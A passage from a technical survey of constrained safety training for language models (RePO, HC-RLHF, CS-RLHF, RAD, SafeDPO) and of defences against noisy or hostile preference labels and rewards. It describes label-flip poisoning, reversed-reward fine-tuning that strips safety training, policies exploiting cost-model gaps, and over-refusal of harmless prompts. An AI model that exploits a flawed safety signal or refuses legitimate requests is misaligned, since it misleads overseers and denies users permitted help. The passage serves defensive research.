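Of the six methods in this section, three replace the limit on average harm. The other three keep it but add a statistical test, simplify the penalty or reduce the compute needed for training. All six come with proofs, but none of the proofs covers harm as people judge it.

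### Penalising each unsafe answer

Peng, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization*, call the problem "safety compensation", because safe answers compensate for harmful ones. Their method, RePO, uses the objective

$$\max_\theta\;\mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)-\lambda\max(C(x,y),\,0)\big]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$$

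The reward, cost and KL penalty are the same as in Safe RLHF. But only harmful answers add to the cost term, so a safe answer cannot cancel out a harmful one.

In each round, RePO separates the rollouts by cost. Those with a cost of zero or less train the policy for helpfulness alone. Those with a positive cost use Safe RLHF's combined advantage, which weighs reward against cost. The penalty weight then grows:

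$$\lambda\leftarrow\min\big(\lambda+\alpha\,\overline{\max(C,0)},\;\lambda_{\max}\big)$$

The bar denotes the average over the batch. With $\alpha=0.1$ and $\lambda$ starting at 1, the ten answers above raise $\lambda$ to 1.08. An ordinary multiplier would fall to 0.99, because the average cost is below the limit. RePO's weight never falls, so it cannot oscillate, but training also cannot lower it if it grows too large. The cap $\lambda_{\max}$ limits how large it can get.

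RePO should also reduce the policy's incentive to refuse harmless requests, because a refusal and an ordinary safe answer both count as zero. This is only a prediction, since the main results include no refusal rate.

Peng and colleagues prove that the objective is equivalent to maximising reward while never giving a harmful answer, provided $\lambda$ can grow without limit. The usual theory of multipliers does not apply here because it relies on Slater's condition, which requires a policy whose average cost is strictly below the limit. The limit is zero and no cost counts as less than zero, so no such policy exists. A trained language model can only approximate the goal of never giving a harmful answer, because it gives every possible answer some probability, however small.

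The experiments used the reward and cost models that Dai and colleagues had released. The cost model supplied the first two columns of results.

| Model | Average cost | Safe by cost model | Safe by GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca-7B before training | 6.2 | 44% | 24% |
| Alpaca-7B, Safe RLHF | −12.5 | 91% | 51% |
| Alpaca-7B, RePO | −13.9 | 96% | 72% |
| Llama-3.2-3B before training | 7.5 | 42% | 22% |
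| Llama-3.2-3B, Safe RLHF | −6.9 | 77% | 46% |
| Llama-3.2-3B, RePO | −12.4 | 91% | 69% |

On Llama, Safe RLHF reached an average cost far below zero, yet 23% of its answers were harmful according to the cost model. RePO reduced that to 9% and also scored higher on helpfulness. The Llama comparison is fairer than the Alpaca one, because the Alpaca baseline was a model Dai and colleagues had already trained and released. A stricter average limit might have narrowed the gap, but the table has no results for one.

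GPT-4 rated far fewer answers safe than the cost model did. Most of the prompts in the GPT-4 evaluation came from other datasets, so the difference does not measure the cost model's errors alone. But RePO had trained against that cost model, so GPT-4's lower figures are probably closer to what users would see.

### Testing the finished model

A measured average can fall below the limit by luck, because it comes from a finite sample of answers. Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*, address this with a method called HC-RLHF:

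1. The team sets aside some prompts for a final test.
2. Training uses a pessimistic limit, under which the average cost plus $K$ times the standard deviation must not exceed $\tau$. The factor $K$ gets smaller as the training batch and the test set get larger.
3. The trained model answers the test prompts, and the team computes an upper bound on the average cost.
4. If the bound is at or below $\tau$, the team accepts the model. Otherwise the method returns "No Solution Found".

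The upper bound comes from Student's t-test:

$$U=\bar C+t\,\frac{s}{\sqrt m}$$

Here $\bar C$ is the average cost of the $m$ test answers and $s$ is their standard deviation. The number $t$ depends on the confidence level and is about 1.28 for 90% confidence and a large sample. If the average is −0.5 and the standard deviation is 5, the bound with 100 test answers is about 0.15, so the model fails a limit of zero. With 400 answers, the bound is −0.18 and the model passes. The published algorithm compares the bound with zero whatever the limit is, so anyone using another limit has to subtract it from the costs first.

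At 90% confidence, the procedure has at most a 10% chance of accepting a model that breaks the limit. The test still concerns the average, so passing it does not guarantee that 90% of the answers are safe. For example, a policy might give nine answers with a cost of −1 for every one with a cost of 8. The standard deviation is 2.7, so on 4,000 test prompts the bound would typically be about −0.05, and the policy would pass even though 10% of its answers are harmful.

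The pessimistic limit discourages extreme costs during training, but it penalises extremely low costs as much as extremely high ones. If costs have an average of zero and a standard deviation of 5, answers with costs of 10 and −10 both get an extra penalty of $10\lambda K$.

The guarantee holds only if the test answers are independent and their average cost is close to normally distributed. Large samples usually satisfy the second condition, but rare and severe harm can break it. Suppose 99% of answers cost −1 and 1% cost 120. The true average is 0.21, above the limit. A test of 100 answers has a 37% chance of containing none of the severe ones, in which case the model passes, so the real error rate is 37%, not 10%. Hoeffding's inequality, which Chittepu and colleagues mention as an alternative, does not assume a normal distribution but requires a known range for the costs.

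A second weakness is that HC-RLHF trains its cost model only on comparisons, without the safety labels that fix the zero point in Safe RLHF. An average cost below zero therefore does not necessarily mean that a policy is safe.

In 30 runs on Qwen2-1.5B, every model passed the test, and none broke the limit on a large separate dataset. If the runs were independent, this result would be consistent with any failure rate up to about 9.5%, which is within the promised 10%. But the test never had to reject an unsafe model, so the experiment does not show how well it would do so.

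Another experiment compared HC-RLHF with Safe RLHF on Llama-3.2-3B at five limits. HC-RLHF met all of them, while Safe RLHF missed the two strictest, −9 and −12. Chittepu and colleagues ran each setting only once, which they say is too little to judge failure rates. On 100 new prompts, GPT-4 preferred HC-RLHF for harmlessness 46 times and Safe RLHF 29 times, with 25 ties.

### A fixed penalty that switches off at the limit

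Pandit and colleagues keep the average limit but remove the changing multiplier. Their method, CS-RLHF, combines the safety classifier described earlier with a fixed penalty:

$$\max_\theta\;\mathbb{E}[r(x,y)]-\lambda\max\big(\mathbb{E}[c(x,y)]-d,\;0\big)$$

Here $d$ is the limit and $c$ is the classifier's probability of harm. RePO sets negative costs to zero before averaging, but CS-RLHF averages first. If $d$ were zero, CS-RLHF would not penalise a batch with nine costs of −1 and one of 8, because the average is −0.1. Pandit and colleagues acknowledge that the CS-RLHF objective does not enforce safety on each answer.

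The weight no longer needs to be exactly right. In the earlier example with two possible answers, an ordinary fixed weight had to be exactly 1 to give the harmful answer its permitted probability of 30%. Under the CS-RLHF objective, any weight of 1 or more gives that result, because reducing that probability below 30% would lose reward without lowering the penalty further.

Pandit and colleagues prove that the best policy exceeds the limit by at most $\epsilon$ if $\lambda\ge R_{\max}/\epsilon$, where every reward lies between $-R_{\max}$ and $R_{\max}$. The proof also needs the best safe policy to have an average reward of at least zero, which the theorem does not assume. Suppose $R_{\max}=1$, $\epsilon=0.1$ and $\lambda=10$. The best safe policy has a reward of −1, and another policy has a reward of 1 but exceeds the limit by 0.15. After subtracting $\lambda$ times the excess, their totals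 are −1 and −0.5, so the policy that breaks the limit scores higher. Doubling $\lambda$ would repair the proof. The theorem also omits the KL penalty used in training.

In practice, the researchers chose the weight by trying several values instead of using $R_{\max}$. With $\lambda=30$, every answer counted as safe under their own cost model, even on jailbreak prompts, but helpfulness fell sharply. It probably fell because training estimates the average from small batches, and a batch slightly above the limit triggers the whole penalty. CS-RLHF therefore still requires searching for a weight, though in theory a wide range should work.

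Human raters compared CS-RLHF with Safe RLHF on 1,172 prompts. They preferred CS-RLHF for harmlessness 677 times to 455 and for helpfulness 602 times to 503. CS-RLHF changed both the cost model and the penalty, so the comparison does not show which change helped. Pandit and colleagues leave separating their effects to future work.

### Constraining the whole distribution of costs

*Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation* (Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues, 2026), which shares two authors with HC-RLHF, compares whole cost distributions instead of average costs. Its method, RAD, uses the quantile function $Q(q)$, the cost that a share $q$ of answers stay at or below. For example, only the worst 10% of answers have a cost above $Q(0.9)$.

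The ideal is first-order stochastic dominance, which means that the trained policy's cost is no higher than the reference model's at any quantile. Few pairs of policies satisfy this exactly, so RAD requires a minimum total improvement:

$$\int_0^1 w(q)\,\max\big(Q_{\mathrm{ref}}(q)-Q_\theta(q),\;0\big)\,dq\;\ge\;\kappa$$

The weights $w(q)$ determine which answers count most. Equal weights give the average cost, while putting all the weight above $q=0.9$ gives the average cost of the worst tenth of answers, a measure called CVaR in finance.

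This requirement is weaker than dominance because it counts improvements and ignores deterioration. Suppose the reference model gives ten answers, nine with cost 0 and one with cost 5, while the trained policy gives nine with cost −12 and one with cost 20. With equal weights, the total improvement is 10.8, which satisfies $\kappa=10$ even though the highest cost has risen from 5 to 20. If only the worst tenth counts, the improvement is zero and the policy fails.

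Chittepu and colleagues prove that the chosen risk measure falls by at least $\kappa$ if no quantile gets worse. They say any worsening typically shrinks towards zero as training converges, but the formula gives little reason to expect this. At quantiles where the trained policy is worse than the reference model, the maximum is zero and stays at zero after a small change, so the constraint does not push the cost back down. RAD smooths the formula to make training possible, which reduces this problem but does not remove it.

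The experiments used Qwen2.5-3B with $\kappa=10$, a comparable limit of −10 for Safe RLHF, and three random seeds. They measured the share of safe answers with the cost model used in training, and used GPT-4o-mini to compare answers on HarmBench.

| Training | Safe answers | HarmBench wins and losses against Safe RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Safe RLHF | 93% ± 0 | – |
| RAD, equal weights | 92% ± 5 | 38%, 40% |
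| RAD, near the 90th percentile | 88% ± 10 | 40%, 32% |
| RAD, worst tenth | 97% ± 0 | 29%, 25% |
| RAD, weights rising with $q^2$ | 96% ± 1 | 30%, 21% |

RAD with equal weights did no better than Safe RLHF, so constraining the distribution did not help by itself. Weights that rise towards the worst answers gave the clearest gain. The version trained on the worst tenth lowered the cost of those answers, but its average cost was higher than Safe RLHF's and its answers were less helpful. Part of any difference between the two methods may come from the training algorithm, since RAD used a simpler one than Safe RLHF's PPO.

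### Turning the constraint into a loss on preference pairs

Constrained DPO and SafeDPO avoid reinforcement learning. They start from a known result about the KL penalty. For a fixed multiplier $\lambda$, the best policy is

$$\pi^*(y\mid x)\;\propto\;\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{r(x,y)-\lambda C(x,y)}{\beta}\right)$$

Rearranging this gives $r-\lambda C$ as $\beta\log(\pi^*/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$ plus a term that depends only on the prompt. That term cancels when training compares two answers to the same prompt. The policy's own probabilities can therefore replace the scores in the usual pairwise loss:

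$$\mathcal{L}=-\mathbb{E}\big[\log\sigma\big(\hat r(y_w)-\hat r(y_l)-m\big)\big],\qquad \hat r(y)=\beta\,\big(\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)-\log\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\big)$$

Here $\hat r(y)$ is the score that the policy's probabilities imply for an answer, $y_w$ is the answer that training should favour, $y_l$ is the other answer, and $m$ is a margin that only SafeDPO uses.

**Constrained DPO.** Liu and colleagues score every answer in a fixed dataset with a reward model and a cost model, then randomly relabel each pair, with better odds for the answer that has the higher $r-\lambda C$. In the earlier example of the leaving-party joke, the milder joke has a 43% chance of becoming the favoured answer at $\lambda=0.4$ and an 82% chance at $\lambda=1$. After training, the team samples answers from the new policy, measures their average cost, adjusts $\lambda$ and repeats.

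With $\lambda=1$, the average reward was 2.90 and the average cost −9.47. The released Safe RLHF model, which started from a different base model, had a reward of 0.39 and a cost of −11.64. With $\lambda=0.4$, the reward rose to 4.26 and the cost to −0.58. Liu and colleagues considered this the best model because it had the highest reward of those that met the limit, but perhaps 49% of its answers were harmful. Training took less computation, but it still limited only the average cost.

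The proof requires enough relabelled pairs to recover $r-\lambda C$ exactly. A fixed dataset with a few answers per prompt cannot provide that.

**SafeDPO.** Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *SafeDPO*, start from the stricter requirement that harmful answers have zero probability. This is equivalent to giving them a reward of minus infinity, so any safe answer beats any harmful one. Training then needs only helpfulness preferences and a safe or unsafe label for each answer:

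| More helpful answer | Less helpful answer | Treatment of the pair |
|---|---|---|
| safe | safe or unsafe | keep |
| unsafe | safe | swap the preference |
| unsafe | unsafe | discard |

When the favoured answer is safe and the other is unsafe, $m$ takes a positive value $\Delta$. With $\Delta=5$, the loss keeps pushing the two answers apart until the difference in their scaled log probabilities is well above 5. *BSO* (2026) describes the margin as a heuristic that does not follow from the original objective, while Kim and colleagues prove that it leaves the best policy unchanged. These claims are compatible because the best policy separates safe and harmful answers by an infinite amount, which a finite margin does not change. Real training stops long before that point, so the margin still affects the result, and a margin of 50 made the answers less helpful.

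The proofs assume that rewards are bounded and that the reference model gives safe answers at least some minimum probability on every prompt. Both assumptions are reasonable, since a refusal is nearly always possible. The proofs also assume that training reaches the optimum, which is harder to satisfy because it would require pairs covering every answer the model might give, and the dataset had about 27,000 pairs.

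Human annotators found some harmful answers from SafeDPO, despite a proof that such answers disappear. The five annotators rated 94.3% of its answers safe, compared with 93.2% for Safe RLHF and 43% for the model before safety training. GPT-4 had rated 100% of SafeDPO's answers safe on the full test set.

Kim and colleagues also used XSTest, which has 250 harmless prompts that look alarming and 200 harmful ones. GPT-5.1 judged the answers.

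| Training | Harmless prompts refused | Safe answers to harmful prompts |
|---|---|---|
| DPO on helpfulness | 0% | 14.5% |
| DPO without pairs that favour an unsafe answer | 0.4% | 26.5% |
| Safe RLHF | 3.2% | 84.5% |
| SafeDPO | 12.4% | 100% |

SafeDPO fully or partly refused about four times as many harmless prompts as Safe RLHF. Filtering out the pairs that favoured harmful answers (second row) achieved little, because it also removed the cases where the harmful answer was most appealing. SafeDPO instead reverses the preference in many of those pairs and trains the policy to avoid the harmful answer.

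### What training misses without new answers

A preference loss depends only on the probabilities of the answers in the dataset. Suppose a policy gives a safe answer and a harmful one a probability of 20% each, and training lowers these to 10% and 0.1%. The loss improves because the safe answer is now 100 times as likely as the harmful one. But nearly 30 percentage points of probability have moved to other answers, and the dataset does not show whether those are safe. With PPO, the policy would soon sample some of them, and the cost model could penalise them.

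Constrained DPO samples new answers to set the multiplier but does not train on them. If the policy starts producing a new kind of harmful answer, the average cost rises and $\lambda$ goes up. The method then only relabels the old pairs, which may contain nothing similar.

Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Safety Alignment via Balanced Direct Preference Optimization*, report that safety training with DPO also overfits severely. They attribute this to the model learning one answer in a pair better than the other. Yang, Nian and colleagues (2026), in *Cat-DPO*, describe models that are safe on average but relatively unsafe in a few categories of harm. They give each category its own adaptive margin.

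A team can recover some of what is missing by working in rounds, in which it trains on pairs, samples answers from the new policy, labels them and trains again. This keeps the simple loss but brings back the labelling work, since SafeDPO needs a safety label for every new answer.

### From learned costs to harm as people judge it

A proof about a cost model is only as reliable as that model's scores. Pandit and colleagues had experts check answers that the CS-RLHF cost model had passed as safe. The experts found that 56 of 898 such answers from the CS-RLHF policy were unsafe (6.2%), as were 72 of 786 from the Safe RLHF policy (9.2%). A policy could therefore satisfy this cost model on every answer and still be harmful about once in 16 answers. Further training could raise that share, because it rewards unsafe answers that the cost model misses.

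The guarantees also depend on the mix of prompts. Suppose 10% of prompts are hostile, with an average cost of 5, and the rest have an average cost of −1. The overall average is −0.4, which meets a limit of zero. If the hostile share rises to 20% after release, the average rises to +0.2 even though the model hasn't changed. The HC-RLHF proof explicitly assumes that the mix of prompts stays the same. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* gives a similar warning about prompts used to set a multiplier. Testing hostile and ordinary prompts separately, with a limit for each, would protect against a change in the mix, though not against new kinds of attack.

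HC-RLHF's final test can also use human labels, so that the guarantee doesn't depend on the cost model. People label each test answer as harmful or safe, and the team computes an upper bound on how often the model gives answers that people consider harmful, at least on prompts like those in the test. An exact binomial bound suits this better than a t-test when harm is rare.

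## When the preference labels or the reward are wrong or hostile

Every defence against toxic output relies on some signal of which answers are toxic. That signal can be wrong because people labelled the data honestly but for another purpose, or because someone changed the labels or the reward to favour harm. Cleaning the data helps with honest mistakes. A defence against a hostile reward works only if it relies on something the attacker does not control.

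### Honest preferences that do not reduce toxicity

*More RLHF, More Trust?* (Li, Krishna and Lakkaraju, 2025) tested whether training on general-purpose preferences makes models less toxic. The models were Llama-7B and three sizes of Pythia (1.4, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters). They trained on about 100,000 comparisons from HH-RLHF, Anthropic's collection of human judgements about helpfulness and harmlessness. Each model learned to imitate the preferred answers through supervised fine-tuning, then went through either PPO or DPO.

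Toxicity was measured as the highest Perspective API score among five continuations of a prompt, averaged over about 1,200 provocative prompts. It rose slightly after supervised fine-tuning and fell slightly after PPO or DPO. The net change was negligible and probably within the margin of error. Results were similar with harmless prompts and with system prompts that invited abuse.

The training data may explain this. Preferred answers had an average toxicity of 0.13, with 5.7% scoring above 0.5, compared with 0.18 and 8.6% for rejected answers. The comparisons therefore favour less toxic answers on average, but the imitation stage trains on every preferred answer, including roughly 5,700 toxic ones. Li and colleagues think the two effects roughly cancel out. A toxic answer can be correctly labelled as the better of two and still be a bad example to copy, so if they are right, filtering the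 imitation data separately would help, though they did not test this.

Other properties changed much more. The models' agreement with stereotypes rose from below 40% to above 80%, and their accuracy on a truthfulness test fell by a quarter. However, they got better at recognising immoral actions.

To find the responsible examples, Li and colleagues used influence functions, which estimate how the loss on a test example $z'$ would change if a training example $z$ counted slightly more:

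$$I(z,z')=-\nabla L(z')^{\top}H^{-1}\,\nabla L(z)$$

Here $L$ is the loss and $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives of the average training loss. This resembles the inner product used to score rollouts, but $H^{-1}$ also accounts for how sharply the change would raise the loss on the rest of the data. Computing $H^{-1}$ exactly is infeasible for a large model, so they used an approximation called DataInf. Each test example paired the model's outputs before and after a training stage, so the scores show which training examples pushed the model in the direction it moved. For PPO, they traced the reward model's training, because the policy never trains on the preference pairs directly.

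In one pair suspected of affecting toxicity, a user asked for bad words to say. The preferred answer listed some, and the rejected one asked what the user meant. Li and colleagues picked such pairs by hand and found that the scores mostly matched their expectations. They propose deleting harmful examples but did not retrain a model without them, so it is unknown whether this would reduce toxicity. They also justify the approximation by saying that the losses are convex, but the losses are convex in the model's scores, not in a neural network's parameters.

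*Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions* (2025) provides a stricter test, because the researchers knew which labels were wrong. They flipped labels in the helpfulness part of HH-RLHF to imitate annotators who favour long or flattering answers, then trained reward models on the altered data. Influence functions detected the flipped pairs better than every baseline the researchers tried.

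### Cleaning preference pairs before training

Estimates of how many labels are wrong vary widely between datasets. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (Pan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) used Cleanlab, a tool that flags labels that look inconsistent with a model's predictions. It flagged 39% of HH-RLHF and 48% of Stanford Human Preferences (SHP), but only 1.4% of PKU-SafeRLHF. These percentages are not measured error rates, because an ambiguous pair or a weak model can also trigger a flag.

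Yeh and Li (2025) compared 13 cleaning methods on four datasets in *Clean First, Align Later*. They trained Llama3-8B with DPO on each cleaned dataset and scored its answers with a reward model not used in the cleaning. The table shows the average scores for two ways of finding bad pairs. In one, GPT-4o judged each pair. In the other, a pair counted as bad if more than half of six public reward models disagreed with its label.

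| Cleaning | HH-RLHF | UltraFeedback | PKU-SafeRLHF | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.00 | 4.11 | 6.32 | 6.51 |
| GPT-4o, remove pairs | 6.11 | 4.19 | 6.93 | 5.66 |
| GPT-4o, flip labels | 5.77 | 3.99 | 5.75 | 5.30 |
| Majority vote, remove pairs | 7.29 | 4.25 | 8.48 | 6.83 |
| Majority vote, flip labels | 7.01 | 4.03 | 3.18 | 5.46 |

Removing suspicious pairs usually worked better than flipping their labels, scoring higher in 16 of 20 comparisons across the five methods that Yeh and Li tried both ways. Flipping helps only if the other answer is better. If both answers are harmful, neither label is useful. Yeh and Li also read a sample of the removed HelpSteer2 pairs and found that many had vague prompts, which changing the label could not fix.

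Pairs with two harmful answers also help explain why the vote beat the single judge. GPT-4o had to choose one answer, so about half the time it agreed with the existing label and the pair stayed in the dataset. The six models tended to split their votes on these pairs, which made removal more likely.

Removing only the pairs that all six models rejected, however, cut the PKU-SafeRLHF score to 3.27, about half the score without cleaning. The majority vote removed all of those pairs and more, so it is unclear why removing fewer did so much damage. Scores may vary a lot between training runs. The benchmark also measures general answer quality, not toxicity, and without known correct labels there is no way to tell how many good pairs each method discarded.

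Pan and colleagues instead exclude suspicious labels while training the reward model. Their method, SelectiveRM, compares each label with the model's predictions for answers of similar meaning and leaves out a set share of the labels, starting with those that fit worst. If nine similar answers are labelled "harmful" and a tenth is labelled "safe", the method will probably leave out the tenth label. The share should roughly equal the error rate of the labels, which a team has to estimate.

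SelectiveRM cut the reward model's mean squared error from 0.089 to 0.057 on PKU-SafeRLHF with artificially flipped labels. The final policy improved much less. After GRPO, the HarmBench safety score rose from 0.727 to 0.745 for Qwen2.5-7B and from 0.953 to 0.965 for Llama-2-7B. Pan and colleagues warn that the method may fail if wrong labels form a consistent pattern. For example, if an attacker relabels eight of ten similar unsafe answers as safe, the two correct labels become the outliers.

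A small trusted set of labels provides an independent check when cleaning preference data. *Metadata-Free Meta-Reweighted Direct Preference Optimization under Noisy Preference Labels* (2026) built one for a comparison, using 512 pairs from the HH data and flipping a label only if three language models all judged it wrong. For safety training, people should check such a set by hand, because three language models can make the same mistake.

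### Labels flipped on purpose

An attacker who can flip only a limited number of preference labels would target the pairs where a flip does the most damage. The defence in *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (Yang, Xu and Lai, 2026) removes those pairs without trying to identify which ones were flipped.

The analysis covers log-linear policies, which have fixed features and one trainable weight per feature. Let $v$ be the difference between the feature vectors of a pair's two answers. The gradient of the DPO loss is $\beta(\sigma(z)-1)v$ with the correct label and $\beta\sigma(z)v$ with the flipped one, where $z$ is the policy's current margin between the answers. Flipping a label therefore always changes the gradient by $\beta v$, so a team can calculate the size of the change, $\beta\lVert v\rVert$, before training and without knowing which labels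 are correct.

Yang and colleagues flipped 30% of 160,000 SHP training pairs and measured the trained policy's KL divergence from a policy trained on the clean data. When they flipped the pairs that would do the most damage, ordinary DPO ended at 0.155. Removing the 48,000 highest-scoring pairs reduced this to 0.018, and giving them less weight reduced it to 0.064. Removal helped much less against flips chosen to steer the policy towards a particular target. With the same added penalty for moving away from the starting policy, the divergence was 0.118 with removal and 0.130 without it.

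Removal also discards good data, and this loss can outweigh the benefit when the attacker flips fewer pairs. The proof requires removing at least as many pairs as the attacker flipped. Even then, its general upper bound on the gradient error is never lower than the simplest bound for ordinary DPO. The evidence that removal helps therefore comes from the experiments, which used sentence embeddings as features and did not measure toxicity.

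### Defences built into the weights

Cleaning labels does not help if someone trains the model with a reward that favours harm. Rosati and colleagues studied this threat in *Defending against Reverse Preference Attacks is Difficult* (2024) and found that defences that controlled the training loss could protect a model, but defences built into the weights beforehand were less effective. Two later methods are meant to make weight-based defences work against reinforcement learning, which needs differences in reward between sampled answers. If a policy refuses a request 99% of the time, four samples include a non-refusal only about 4% of the time, compared with about 94% if it refuses half the time.

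**Reward Neutralization.** *Fight Fire with Fire* (Cao, 2025) trains a model to refuse harmful requests as briefly as possible. The defensive reward is highest for a bare refusal and lower for any explanation or detail, which leaves little for a hostile reward to reinforce. Cao used 60 to 80 prompts for each of two kinds of harm, biochemical hazards and cybercrime, and then trained three models for 200 steps with a harmful reward. The table gives harm scores from 0 to 10 on new prompts after those steps.

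| Model | Standard | Reward Neutralization |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 9.0 | 1.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 7.9 | 2.0 |
| Ministral-8B | 7.3 | 0.0 |

The scores came from the same kind of reward model used in the harmful training, and no outside judge checked them. A low score also does not always mean a proper refusal. One defended model ended up answering "As a responsible Bulletin Premiere Saved." Cao reports no tests of ordinary ability or over-refusal, so it is unknown whether the method makes models less useful.

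In *Token Buncher*, Feng, Wang and colleagues (2026; method from 2025) reduce the entropy of a model's answers to harmful requests. Entropy measures how evenly the model spreads probability over possible next tokens. They prove that the size of the policy gradient is at most a constant times the square root of the average entropy, so cutting entropy a hundredfold lowers this limit tenfold.

Minimising entropy directly on a fixed set of prompts barely helped. After harmful training, 40.5% of answers on HarmBench were harmful, compared with 45.0% without a defence. Feng and colleagues therefore use reinforcement learning that rewards low entropy on harmful prompts and closeness to the original model on harmless ones. They also train the model to give its chosen token 99% of the probability on harmful prompts and spread the other 1% randomly. If later training shifts probability away from the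 refusal, it amplifies this noise and the text tends to become gibberish.

The table shows results for Qwen2.5-7B. The harm figures were measured after GRPO training with a harmful reward, and the last two columns before it. GSM8K tests school mathematics. The middle four defences were designed mainly against supervised fine-tuning on harmful examples.

| Defence | Harmful, HarmBench | Harmful, StrongREJECT | GSM8K accuracy | XSTest harmless prompts answered |
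|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.0% | 78.6% | 89.4% | 98.4% |
| RepNoise | 48.5% | 75.4% | 77.0% | 44.4% |
| CTRAP | 34.5% | 68.7% | 60.2% | 80.0% |
| Booster | 38.3% | 57.2% | 69.0% | 75.6% |
| SEAM | 42.5% | 71.9% | 36.4% | 59.6% |
| Token Buncher | 0.8% | 0.3% | 87.6% | 96.0% |

Token Buncher kept harmful answers below 2% for all three models under all four reinforcement-learning algorithms tested. Across three tests of mathematics and general knowledge, score changes ranged from −2.6 to +2.4 points. The share of harmless XSTest prompts that the models answered fell by 2.4 to 3.2 percentage points. The models could still learn new tasks, and the defence still worked after that training.

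Protection was weaker when the harmful training used prompts very unlike those in the defensive data, with about 14% of answers harmful. Adding a tenth of these unfamiliar prompts to the defensive data cut this to below 1%, so the defence depends on how many kinds of harm the developer anticipates. If harmful training starts with supervised fine-tuning, the defended model loses ordinary ability as it becomes harmful. Feng and colleagues found that adding SEAM strengthened this effect, but they note that defences against supervised fine-tuning remain imperfect.

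### Each defence under a reversed reward

No study has tested the main defences against a fully reversed reward, but simple examples show what to expect.

Reversing the reward changes the sign of every advantage, so each rollout's gradient reverses. If the target gradient comes from the same reward, it reverses too, and the influence score, which is the product of the two gradients, stays the same. The filter then keeps the same rollouts as before, but each now pushes the policy the wrong way.

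In the earlier influence example, suppose a step along the first coordinate makes answers more civil. Reversing the reward changes the gradients of the four rollouts to $(-2,-1)$, $(1,-3)$, $(-0.5,1)$ and $(0.5,1)$.

| Target | Rollouts kept | Average step |
|---|---|---|
| No filter | all four | $(-0.25,\,-0.5)$ |
| From the reversed reward, $(-1,0)$ | 1 and 3 | $(-1.25,\,0)$ |
| From a trusted set, $(1,0)$ | 2 and 4 | $(0.75,\,-1)$ |

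A filter that relies on the hostile reward makes the policy abusive five times as fast as no filter. With a trusted target, the filter moves the policy in the right direction, but only because two rollouts happen to push it that way. If none did, the filter would drop them all, and training should skip the update. The trusted set also needs its own labels or scores. InfOES takes these from the reward model, so a hostile reward would reverse its target too.

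Filtering out toxic rollouts is usually wasteful in PPO, but it helps when the reward is reversed because those rollouts then have positive advantages. In the earlier example with a 20% chance of a slur, the reversed reward raises the slur's logit by 0.32 per unit of learning rate. An independent filter that removes every slur cuts this to 0.064. The logit still rises because making the polite and bland answers less likely makes the slur more likely. A safer rule also drops harmless rollouts with negative advantages. Under a fully reversed reward, that could remove the whole batch and leave the policy unchanged.

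**Penalties and constraints.** Suppose a hostile reward model scores an abusive answer 2 and a civil one 0, while an independent cost model scores them +1 and −1. If the cost is subtracted with a fixed weight of 0.5, the abusive answer still scores higher, 1.5 to 0.5. A Lagrange multiplier can rise until the civil answer scores higher, which happens once the multiplier passes 1. If the attacker multiplies the reward by ten, the multiplier has to pass 10, so a defender should rescale or cap any reward that an outsider supplies.

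Even when a constraint on average harm holds, the policy will produce as much harm as the limit allows, so penalising each unsafe answer is a better choice. The reward also favours any harm that the cost model misses, so the policy will find those gaps faster than it would by accident. If the cost model was trained on the same reversed labels, harmful answers lower the measured cost, and the constraint does nothing.

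**Preference pairs with safety labels.** SafeDPO holds up well against an attacker who can flip preferences but not safety labels, because it always favours a safe answer over a harmful one. Flipped preferences between two safe answers would still make the model less helpful.

The KL penalty slows the damage from a wrong or hostile reward, but training still moves the model toward the outputs that reward favours. The penalty helps only if the reference model is safe and the attacker cannot lower the penalty's weight, $\beta$.

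### Who has to control what

These defences differ mainly in which part of training the defender has to control.

| Situation | What an attacker may control | What the defender must control |
|---|---|---|
| A developer buys preference labels | some of the labels | a hand-checked sample, the cost model's labels and the final test |
| A customer fine-tunes a hosted model | the prompts, labels and perhaps the reward | the training loss, cost model, trusted target set, KL penalty and release decision |
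| Anyone downloads the weights | the whole training process | the weights before release |

A company that hosts fine-tuning can combine most of the defences. It can filter the customer's data, add its own constraint to the loss and refuse to release a model that fails a separate safety test. The customer should not be able to choose the judge or the cost threshold.

None of that is possible once the weights are public, because whoever trains the model can delete the constraint or the filter. Only defences trained into the model before release, such as Reward Neutralization and Token Buncher, still apply. The developer cannot update them in copies already downloaded, so the training has to cover new kinds of harmful prompt in advance.

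## Comparing the defences on equal terms and accepting a model

No published study appears to compare rollout selection with a reward change or a constraint as a defence against toxicity in the same model. A team choosing between them has to compare results from experiments that measure different things. The selection studies score toxic continuations from GPT-Neo 2.7B, while the constraint studies mostly count harmful answers from chat models.

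The same methods can rank in nearly opposite orders on toxicity and harmfulness. Liang and colleagues scored five methods with both a harmlessness model and the Perspective API. These are the results for Llama-3.1-8B. Higher harmlessness scores and lower toxicity scores are better.

| Method | Harmlessness | Toxicity |
|---|---|---|
| Reward Soup | 5.57 | 0.066 |
| Safe RLHF | 5.44 | 0.069 |
| Preference vectors | 3.25 | 0.047 |
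| DPO, safety first | −0.45 | 0.046 |
| BFPO | −1.59 | 0.051 |

The last two are versions of DPO that merge the helpfulness and harmlessness preferences into one ranking. The two methods with the best harmlessness scores had the worst toxicity scores, both here and on Llama-3.2-3B, but they had the lowest toxicity on Mistral-7B. The toxicity differences are small, but they give no reason to expect the best method in one kind of study to be the best in the other.

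The reward data alone can also change the result. *CleanRM* (2026) reports GRPO runs on Qwen3-8B that differed only in how the reward model handled noisy labels. Using SelectiveRM instead of no correction raised the safety score from 0.665 to 0.727 on HarmBench and from 0.287 to 0.432 on FFT, another safety benchmark. A gap of that size between two published defences could come entirely from their labels.

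### The closest matched comparisons

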